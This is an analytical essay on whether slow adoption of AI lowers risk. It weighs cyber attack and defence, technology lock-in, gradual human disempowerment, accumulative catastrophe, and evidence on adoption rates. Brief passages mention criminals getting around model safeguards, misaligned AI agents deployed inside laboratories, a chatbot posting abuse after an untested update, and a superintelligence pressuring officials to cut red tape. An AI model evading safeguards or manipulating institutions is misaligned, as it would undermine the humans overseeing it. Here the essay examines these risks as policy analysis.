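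Murphy and Stone summarise a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, extra effort favours attackers, because they keep finding flaws that defenders have missed. Once investment is high, it favours defenders, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a thorough search can remove nearly all of them. Real systems keep changing, so there are always some flaws left to find. But the analysis suggests that AI could help attackers against a company that searches a little for flaws and help defenders at one that searches a lot.

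IAPS points out that defenders can also make thousands of organisations safer at once, without those organisations doing anything, if the maker of a widely used component removes a flaw before releasing it. But Lohn counts shared components and suppliers among the defenders' handicaps, because a flaw in one widely used component, or an attack on one important supplier, can harm every organisation that relies on it.

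*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents that attacked and defended the same computers at the same time. Across 23 contests, the defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time, according to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026). The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it kept the service available and prevented every intrusion.

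These contests suggest that defence is not inherently harder for AI. They barely test the friction argument, because both sides started at the same time and no one had to get a purchase approved or test a repair on a hospital's old equipment. The stricter count gives the argument some support, since the defenders' lead shrank once they had to meet the demands real organisations face.

### The precedent of automated bug-finding

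In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that some tools have been "superhuman" at detecting software flaws for years. Their examples are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something goes wrong, and symbolic execution engines, which work out which inputs would lead a program into each part of its code. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, yet they became mainly defensive without governments having to restrict them. Security organisations paid for much of their development, and defenders could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

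Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society may be able to absorb AI in the same way, since AI builds on decades of such tools. The precedent shows that free access to a powerful tool need not favour attackers. But Kapoor and Narayanan give no figures on how much attackers used fuzzers or how quickly defenders adopted them. After a fuzzer found a flaw, a skilled person also still had to turn it into an attack, and IAPS reports that recent models can do much of that work too. If the need for skilled labour protected trailing-edge companies, AI could remove that protection.

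### Attackers have organisations too

Many attackers belong to organisations, so they may not be able to start using AI at once. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, treat cybercrime as a collection of small start-ups that struggle with new technology as other start-ups do. They also have hardly any outside investors, poor ways of sharing knowledge, and competitors who may prey on them.

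Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that criminals' use of AI was patchy and largely ineffective. AI mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. The safeguards built into AI models also seemed to slow criminals down, though determined users could get around them.

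These businesses had more trouble with administration, customers and getting money out without being caught than with coding, which rarely held them back. Murphy and Stone think that a shortage of skill limits the number of attacks, and they point to the ransomware gang Conti, which advertised jobs with demanding requirements. If tedious logistics are the limit instead, making skill easier to obtain will produce fewer additional attacks than they expect. But logistics is office work, and many companies are now building AI tools to do it.

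The study leaves out governments and serious organised crime, which probably have the most capable attackers. It also describes the typical forum user, but a hospital is exposed as soon as one capable group learns to use an AI tool against it, even if most other criminals are slow to do so.

### Whether the balance ever shifts

A broader reply is based on history. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and an ordinary phone now gives a criminal more computing power than large companies once had. Yet cyberattacks, though they continue, have not overwhelmed the internet. Armies went from swords to aircraft between 1400 and 2013, but deaths in war as a share of population, despite sharp rises and falls, show almost no long-run trend.

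One possible explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. An invading army must hold the land it takes, and a gang of hackers must protect its own computers from rivals and the police. A technology that makes attack easier both helps and threatens the same people, so it may change their relative power very little. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why earlier revolutions did not.

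The historical record does not clearly show that the balance between attack and defence stays stable. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. Death rates in war also depend on politics, medicine and other factors, so they could stay flat even if attacking became much easier or harder.

The stability argument also explains some conflicts better than others. Two rival states both attack and defend, so each has something to gain and something to fear from a new weapon. A criminal gang has far fewer computers to protect than a hospital, and the hospital never attacks anyone, so a tool that makes break-ins easier helps the gang and harms the hospital. The stability argument is therefore weakest for criminal attacks on organisations like hospitals, which are the friction argument's main subject.

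### When the argument holds

Slow diffusion lengthens the exposure window if attackers adopt AI quickly and defenders adopt it slowly. But attackers can't move quickly when an attack needs rare materials or an organisation that takes years to build, and large technology companies have the money and staff to use new defensive tools quickly.

How quickly a fix protects people also depends on who has to install it. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the internet relied on. The repair was simple, and according to Murphy and Stone, the users of affected web servers and browsers could protect themselves quickly. But manufacturers had also built the software into industrial control systems and network equipment. Each had to add the repair to its own product, test it and send it out, which took weeks. Some had gone out of business, so their customers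 never received a fix.

A flaw is most dangerous for slow organisations when every victim has to install the repair, and much less so when one company can repair it for all its customers. The need for each organisation to install repairs also limits what defenders gain from finding flaws first. If software makers use AI to find more flaws, they will publish more fixes, and each fix alerts attackers to a weakness in every system that has not yet installed it. IAPS fears that hospitals and public utilities, which often cannot take their systems offline, will fall further behind. However, Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, has so far found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws disclosed by firms with early access to one powerful model.

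Two clinics can therefore face very different risks even if neither has adopted AI. A large cloud provider that stores one clinic's patient records may repair a flaw before the clinic hears of it, while a clinic that keeps its records on its own server stays exposed until someone finds time to install the update.

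## The view that slow change becomes entrenched before it is noticed

The owners of a hacked network usually learn about the break-in eventually, as Equifax did after eleven weeks. Harm that builds up over years, with no attacker behind it, may never become so obvious. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system draft its discharge letters and later its treatment plans. After fifteen years, it employs few doctors who could write a plan without help, though nobody there ever decided to depend on the system. If the system then turns out to recommend cheap treatments over good ones, the hospital can't simply switch it off.

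Some critics think slow diffusion does little to prevent this kind of entrenchment and may even hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the years of slow spread as time to adapt, but people can only adapt to a problem they have noticed.

### The Collingridge dilemma

This worry predates AI. In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that these problems occur together because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their social and economic life, and the same process makes it hard to remove.

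Slower diffusion leaves more years in which to act, but whether this helps depends on what drives the discovery of harm and what drives entrenchment. The table is based on reasoning rather than evidence, and real cases will be mixtures of those it shows.

| People discover the harm after | Reversal becomes too costly after | Effect of slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Enough use | Enough use | None |
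| Enough years | Enough use | Helps |
| Enough use | Enough years | Hurts |
| Enough years | Enough years | None |

Suppose a side effect shows up in the statistics once 30% of hospitals use a system, but going back becomes too expensive once 25% do. The warning then comes too late whether adoption takes three years or thirty. Suppose instead that researchers can detect the side effect only by following patients for six years after the system is introduced. If adoption reaches 25% in three years, their warning comes three years too late. If it takes twelve years, the warning comes six years before going back becomes too expensive.

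Some harms from AI are so rare that they show up only among very large numbers of users, so slow adoption delays their discovery. Meanwhile, in hospitals that adopted AI early, the doctors who remember how to work without it retire at the usual rate. Slow adoption can therefore leave these hospitals with fewer doctors who can work without AI by the time a harm is discovered.

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could later correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he regarded as warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. When nobody could tell in advance what correcting a mistake would cost, he preferred pursuing several options with low fixed costs at once, even if this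 meant giving up some economies of scale.

When a hospital subscribes to an AI service, it stops doing some things itself, such as training people to do the work, and this makes the service harder to cancel. That difficulty does not appear in the contract. The subscription looks harmless because the hospital puts up no special building and can cancel at the end of the contract.

Collingridge also doubted that experts would reliably raise the alarm. Genus and Stirling cite the case of lead, where one leading authority's findings in the 1930s came to determine the official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. More time helps little if one person's results dominate the research.

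### How early choices bind later ones

Genus and Stirling connect entrenchment with "lock-in", an idea that the economist W. Brian Arthur developed for technologies with increasing returns. Such technologies become more worthwhile as more people adopt them, perhaps because their makers learn from experience or their users benefit from each other. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that an economy can then become stuck with a technology that is not the best available. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals had turned the paper down, and the theory became prominent only when people realised that high-technology markets worked this way.

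The model is simple enough to try with invented numbers, following the version in Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Imagine that benefits offices have to choose between two ways of handling claims. In arrangement A, an AI system decides and a clerk signs. In arrangement B, a clerk decides and an AI system checks. Half the offices lean towards A and half towards B, and they choose one after another in random order. Every office that has already chosen an arrangement makes it one point more valuable to the next, because the suppliers improve it and more staff know how to use it. With n(A) and n(B) for the numbers that have chosen each, the values are:

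| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Office that leans towards A | 10 + n(A) | 7.5 + n(B) |
| Office that leans towards B | 7.5 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |

At first each office chooses whichever of A and B it leans towards. But if A happens to get three offices ahead, even an office that leans towards B does half a point better with A. It chooses A, which widens the lead, so every later office chooses A too. The same can happen with B. There is a one-in-four chance that the first three offices determine what all later offices choose. On average, this happens after nine offices have chosen.

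Reversal quickly becomes expensive. When A is three offices ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 points would persuade the next office that leans towards B to choose B. Twenty offices later, the subsidy would have to exceed 20.5 points.

The arrangement that becomes entrenched may not be the better one. Suppose every office at first values A at 10 points and B at 8, but each adoption of A raises its value by one point and each adoption of B raises its value by two. The first office chooses A, and so does every office after it. After twenty offices have chosen, A is worth 30 points, while B would have been worth 48 if they had all chosen it instead. Yet each office chose the option that was worth more at the time.

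Arthur deliberately left time out of the model. A technology's value depends on how many people have adopted it, however long they took. If the benefits offices choose a year apart instead of a day apart, lock-in arrives later but is just as likely. Slow diffusion on its own only postpones lock-in, but it helps if someone uses the extra years to compare the two arrangements before one is far ahead, or if offices can choose again when their contracts run out, which the model does not allow.

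Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that the typing bars of an early typewriter would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it survived long after jamming stopped being a problem.

According to a reference article on FindLaw, economists speak of lock-in only when people are stuck with something worse even though they know of a better alternative and could switch to it without great cost. Dependence on AI will often not meet this definition, because going back would be very costly. A hospital without trained doctors, for example, might be right to keep a mediocre AI system. Collingridge's idea of entrenchment fits this case better, because it describes the cost of reversal.

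### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious version of the argument, made by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI or any AI system trying to seize power.

The paper begins with why these institutions serve people, to the extent that they do. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Another, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that the institutions need people in order to function. We hardly notice how important this need is because no society has ever been without it.

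In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of national output, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies therefore need people both to do the work and to buy the results. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink. Without much more redistribution, people then have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

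States also need people. Most governments are funded by taxes citizens pay from their earnings, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future in which states need people less with today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and reliant on automated police would be in a similar position. In culture, AI systems could replace people as artists and even as companions. Some people are already trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI.

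On this view, people can lose influence without anyone agreeing to it, because each step benefits whoever takes it. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers may beat a rival that waits for a manager's approval, and a country that automates its administration may outcompete one that does not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of 100 companies can save 3 units by removing people from its decisions, and each removal does society 5 units of harm through lost human influence, spread evenly over all 100. A company that goes ahead gains 3 units and bears only 0.05 units of the harm it causes. If all of them go ahead, each gains 3 units and loses 5.

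Some steps are hard to see because they are things people stop doing. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace. As those skills become scarcer, AI becomes more necessary. Collingridge described a similar cycle in energy planning. Planners built power stations because they expected demand to grow, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right.

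The usual answer is that institutions keep each other in check, so a democratic state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who had depended on the economy for their income would then depend on the state, just when the state no longer depended on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while the economy grows but no longer have much say in where it is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

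The argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at almost everything, a premise Narayanan and Kapoor reject. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect markets to keep people in charge of directing and checking AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind.

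Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the point. They think that if a person must approve every decision, the approval tends to become a formality, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They put more trust in audits, monitoring and automatic limits on what a system may do.

The market incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may protect people from faulty AI but offer little protection from gradual disempowerment. If an AI system orders the wrong parts, the company using it loses money and has a strong reason to fix it. If a thousand well-run AI systems together leave citizens with less influence over their economy, no company loses money, so none has the same incentive to prevent it.

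"Gradual" change also need not be slow. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the change needs no sudden jump, but they give no timetable, and they worry partly because AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt. Slower diffusion would reduce that problem without changing the incentives.

### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a different account of how small harms could add up to a catastrophe. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing on AI describes "decisive" risks, in which an extremely capable system causes one abrupt disaster. Kasirzadeh adds "accumulative" risks, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a further event, which a healthy society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

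The main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which no single emission of greenhouse gas matters much, and to the story of a frog that fails to notice the water slowly coming to the boil.

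Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, so everyone would eventually notice. Under gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, society might keep running smoothly and growing richer, which could make people's loss of power harder to recognise even when it is complete.

Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, so the pace of disruption matters. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each disruption takes ten points off a society's resilience and its institutions restore two points a year. If disruptions come every year, a society that starts with 100 points loses a net eight a year and is down to 20 after a decade, but if they come every five years, it recovers fully between them. The harms therefore don't accumulate if slow diffusion spaces out the shocks and institutions do repair themselves in between.

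In the 2040 scenario, companies deploy AI rapidly and with little management from the late 2020s, and workers don't have enough time to move to other jobs. The catastrophe is more gradual than a sudden AI takeover, but the economic part of it comes from rapid deployment. Anyone who uses the scenario to argue that slow diffusion is dangerous would have to show that the damage also accumulates when AI spreads over several decades.

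### Why crashes led to rules and feeds did not

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay lists slow, large-scale harms, including growing inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They write that if AI is a normal technology, these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones, a shift they say roughly follows Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk.

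Kasirzadeh's account still depends largely on people who mean harm, such as cyberattackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism", in which companies and other organisations use AI to pursue their ordinary interests. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they consider such harms "unlikely to be existential, but … still extremely serious".

The essay offers little argument for "unlikely". Its main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and also provoked socialist movements. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that industrial workers had power because factories needed them, and that AI could take this power away. Severe harm that lasts for generations need not be existential, unless nobody can ever undo it. The disagreement about existential risk is therefore largely about whether people will keep enough influence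 to correct what has gone wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of transport with social media shows how correction can fail. Makers of self-driving cars that neglected safety lost business, and regulators could threaten to take away their licences. The algorithms that recommend posts on social media are also a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor think social media companies have arguably paid too little attention to safety. Competition seems to have made matters worse, since TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act.

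One reason for the difference is that social media's harms are harder to trace to a cause. When a self-driving car hits someone, the crash has a known time, place and vehicle, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager who spends hours a day on social media becomes depressed, the feed may be the cause, one of several causes, or something the teenager turned to because of the depression. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the research on social media's harms as inconclusive and contested. Companies can keep disputing the evidence while more people build their friendships, businesses and news habits around the feeds.

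The other reason is that people have had more than a century to develop standards for safe transport. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the first decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Crashes were visible in those years, but visibility alone did not make cars safer, because someone also had to be responsible for preventing crashes.

The harm from Epic's sepsis tool was harder to notice than a car crash but easier to notice than the effects of a social media feed. A single missed infection couldn't show that the tool was performing badly, because doctors miss infections without it too. Researchers had to compare its alerts with the outcomes of thousands of hospital stays. Many organisations kept the original version even after the harm had been measured and a better version had come out.

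Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An AI system that controls a crane will probably cause accidents that investigators can trace. One that advises people how to vote, or ranks job applicants slightly unfairly across thousands of companies, may do more damage without causing an incident that anyone could investigate. The slow spread of such uses gives society time to respond only if someone collects evidence from the start. The essay therefore recommends that governments monitor how people use AI and require more openness from the industry. It also describes slow regulation as a problem even if diffusion never speeds up.

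### Measuring dependence and influence

Counting users does not measure how dependent they are on AI. The surveys of American businesses count a firm that could drop its chatbot tomorrow the same as one that would have to close without it. The most direct test would be to take the AI away for a while and see whether people can still do the work, as hospitals and airlines sometimes do when they rehearse for a power failure.

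Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies, though they report no measurements of their own. For the economy, they suggest tracking the share of output that goes to labour, the share that comes from AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the most widely read or watched material is still made by people, and how common close relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest looking at the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and at the role of AI in courts, policing and policy.

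Some of these indicators would be easier to interpret than others. Labour's share of output has been measured for a long time, so a lasting fall below 60% would stand out. But it could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it could hold steady while workers lost their say over what they do. The proportion of decisions that AI makes comes closer to measuring human control but is much harder to count. If a manager approves 200 AI recommendations a day without reading them, the company's records will show 200 human decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn about this kind of rubber-stamping, which would make human control look strongest where it had become a formality.

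Gradual change is harder to notice than sudden change. Suppose an indicator normally moves up or down by one point a year. A sudden fall of ten points would cause alarm, but a decline of half a point a year would be hidden by the ordinary variation, even though it also adds up to ten points after twenty years. Analysts would catch it easily if they compared each year with a fixed starting point instead of with the year before, but they need figures from before the decline began. Slow diffusion gives governments a chance to record those figures. Once most people have worked with AI for a decade, it will be too late to measure what they could do before they had it.

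Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people do more or replacing their influence, and at what point the loss of influence would become critical. Without answers, two analysts could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether people were losing control.

Schools provide some evidence of how firmly AI has taken hold. By October 2026 the public school systems of New York City and Los Angeles had paused the use of AI in classrooms. EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) cites a survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit. Of those whose school had blocked an AI tool, more than half switched to using it on a personal device. This shows how hard it is to enforce a ban, but it doesn't show that the students depended on the tool, since they may simply have liked it.

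### Whether people would push back

The school pauses also count against the idea that AI only ever advances. The education technology writer Audrey Watters mentions such bans in a reply to people who insist that generative AI is "here to stay". In *Present Company Excepted*, Watters (2026) calls this speculation, not fact. Most technologies eventually disappear, sometimes because people decide to spend their time and money on something else.

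Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the same objection to Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in sociological terms. The only feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, as when companies gain money, use it to influence the state and gain more. Jedlička asks why they leave out feedback in the other direction, such as strikes, new political parties or public anger. It would be unusual for a society to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

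Jedlička argues that people who expect AI to take their jobs or their influence may act on that expectation long before it comes true. Similarly, if enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever the state of its accounts. The resulting conflicts over AI could change its course and do serious damage themselves.

Nuclear power is a precedent for the public holding back a technology that had all of Collingridge's warning signs, including long lead times and high capital costs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention it in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute while discussing arms races. Because accidents harmed people near the plants, the technology provoked a powerful backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited its use.

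But nuclear accidents are highly visible, so the precedent is more relevant to AI that resembles transport than to AI that resembles social media. Jedlička also uses historical comparisons mainly to show what could happen, and includes lock-in among the social forces at work. The argument therefore makes resistance plausible but does not show that it would succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a mass protest works partly because the police may refuse to break it up. Both become weaker as AI replaces people. On this view, as in the Collingridge dilemma, people have the most power to push back now, when they have the least evidence of harm.

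Slow diffusion gives people more years to object before a change becomes entrenched. Schools in New York could pause AI in 2026 because their teachers had been teaching without it a few years earlier. If AI had taken over most lessons within two years, parents and teachers might have become as dependent on it as they would after a slower change, with far less time to object. Fast change becomes entrenched too. In Arthur's model, lock-in happens fastest when a run of early adopters all choose the same option before anyone has compared the alternatives. Slow change is worse than fast change only if people lose the ability to go back as the years pass and don't learn about the harm until use is widespread.

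### "Normal" and "normalised"

In a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the word "normal". Watters notes that they published *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI that does not work as advertised, in 2024, and were calling AI normal a year later. Watters doubts that AI had started to work as advertised in between, and suggests that "normal" may really mean "normalised", because society has grown used to false claims about AI.

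Watters also thinks the word "normal" evokes a familiar story in which technology always moves toward progress. Watters challenges that story with the work of the historian David Noble, who studied how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in America after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers who present themselves as servants of progress shield their work from political scrutiny. On this view, people who call a technology normal stop asking who chose it and who gains from it.

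Watters admits that this reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous as an account of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and their worry about the path of capitalism is close to Noble's.

The objection is stronger as a warning about how others will use the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor present "normal technology" partly as advice on how to treat AI, and people tend to stop paying attention to what they regard as normal. A minister who hears that AI is normal may decide that it needs no special monitoring. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor ask for more monitoring, and nobody will see the harms they worry about most without it.

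## The view that harm does not wait for wide adoption

Most of the evidence that AI spreads slowly concerns typical users, such as the average business, hospital or school. But the worst harms may have little to do with typical users. If one capable organisation can cause a harm by itself, that harm can happen before most others have adopted AI.

This is the central argument about diffusion in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*. The group agrees that many organisations will resist AI for as long as they can. But it thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones.

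### Why the average can mislead

According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor's examples come from the 2010s, when only an institution could adopt AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. A doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything looks wrong. The project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

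Companies can also be less careful than hospitals. In 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions after it returned.

The boldest adopters matter more than the average for some outcomes but not for others. A few enthusiastic firms have little effect on national productivity, but when any one of a thousand organisations could cause a harm, the risk depends on the quickest or most reckless of them.

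The S-shaped curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn shows how far apart the two can be. On that curve, the time between 1% of eventual users having adopted a technology and half of them having done so is

ln(99) / b ≈ 4.6 / b years

where b is the steepness of the curve. With b = 1, a fast spread by Griliches's standards, the gap is 4.6 years. With b = 0.2 it is 23 years. A slower spread therefore gives the earliest adopters a longer period in which they have the technology and most others do not. The formula doesn't identify the early adopters, and if they are all dentists with a taste for gadgets, the long gap is harmless.

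How slowly institutions adopt a technology doesn't show what it can do. A hospital's purchasing department may take as long to approve a scheduling program as a model that can design a virus, because the delay comes from the department's approval process.

### Laboratories that use AI to build AI

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and militaries. The argument is strongest for the laboratories, because hardly any of the limits that slow adoption in hospitals apply to them. The comparison below is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

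| Speed limit | Hospital using AI in treatment | Laboratory using AI for its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | A mistake can kill a patient | A failed experiment mostly wastes computing time |
| Law | Regulators oversee medical devices | Few rules cover internal use |
| Tacit knowledge | Suppliers must learn each hospital's habits | The people who build the tool also use it |
| Experiments on people | Trials can take years | Most experiments need no human subjects |

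In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Chips, electricity and the time needed to train each model still limit the laboratories' research, but these limits have little to do with diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that risks arise mainly from deployment is less reassuring when laboratories use AI agents internally. A laboratory that lets agents write and run its code has already deployed them, even if no customer has used them. If the agents are misaligned, the risk begins with that internal use. This is one reason proposals to pace AI development target laboratories.

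Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

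The AI Futures Project also expects gradual growth, but at a much steeper rate. It compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still dangerous to ski. In its 2025 reply, the group expected AI systems to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Both sides predict that AI's role in research will grow smoothly, so evidence of smooth growth can't settle the dispute.

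The AI Futures Project disagrees more sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI must always learn slowly from the real world. In reply to their example of self-driving cars, it points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If future systems need as little data as a teenager, limits on road trials will delay them much less. That seems right about driving, although a teenager already has about sixteen years' experience of how objects and people move. The argument is less convincing for drug trials, where researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however quickly anyone learns from the results.

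The market incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may also work differently in a laboratory. A laboratory in a race may accept more errors to move faster, and people who care about safety may support this if they think a less careful rival would otherwise win. A model can also be dangerous even if it is reliable in everyday use, since it could serve millions of customers well and still help one of them do something terrible.

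The boldest claim in the group's reply is that once laboratories have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they can use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, the slowness of institutions would be temporary. The claim depends on laboratories building such a system and on officials giving way to it.

### Governments and militaries

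There is less evidence about the other two. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but this does not show that their agencies make decisions differently.

The group's more interesting example is a single decision about tariffs. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration had plausibly used AI to set its tariffs on different countries, because popular chatbots suggested much the same odd formula when asked. The government denied it but wouldn't say who had done the calculation. Even if the story is false, an official could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in one sitting, and a survey of working hours would record only a few minutes of use.

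The group points out that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier than the group's scenario had assumed. The group admits that it doesn't know much about what the military does with AI. Signing a contract is closer to buying AI than to adopting it, and armies can be slow to change how they fight. But Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence leaves out military AI, so it gives no reason to expect armies to adopt AI slowly.

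### From the share of users to the share of hours

Much of the argument about the pace of AI goes back to an August 2024 survey of American adults. Its main finding was that 40% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor used the low share of working hours to argue that adoption was much less impressive than the 40% figure suggested.

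They also questioned a popular comparison with the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Computers were expensive, whereas anyone could try a chatbot for free. Search engines and social media might be fairer comparisons, since they were also cheap to try and spread within years rather than decades.

The same survey now runs every quarter and covers adults aged 18 to 64. The figures for all users come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), those for use at work from their companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), and the rest from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

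| Measure | July to September 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for work | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In the current series, the summer 2024 figures for both users and hours are higher than those researchers first reported. Comparing the original 40% with today's 62% therefore overstates the growth.

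The share of people who use AI at all is about ten times the share of working hours it assists. Both have grown, but the share of hours has grown faster, by a little over half in less than two years. Most of that growth came from new users. In a 40-hour week, assisted time per user rose from a little under six hours to about six and a half. This is a rough estimate that divides the share of hours assisted by the share of workers who used AI in the past week, and it assumes that users work as long as everyone else.

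The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that the adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. In this survey, the share of workers using AI has risen every quarter since then, from 37% that summer to 45%. The project also objected that hours are a poor measure of importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and it still transformed shopping. But longer use doesn't prove greater importance either, since a worker who uses AI to tidy up emails can report the same hours as one who uses it to choose suppliers.

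*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partner organisations, which found that 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. The weekly figure is about eleven points below the household survey's. Such gaps are common. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a review of 16 surveys from around mid-2024 whose estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5 to 40%.

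Frequent use seems to be growing fastest. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The figures come from polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, but five months is too short to establish a trend.

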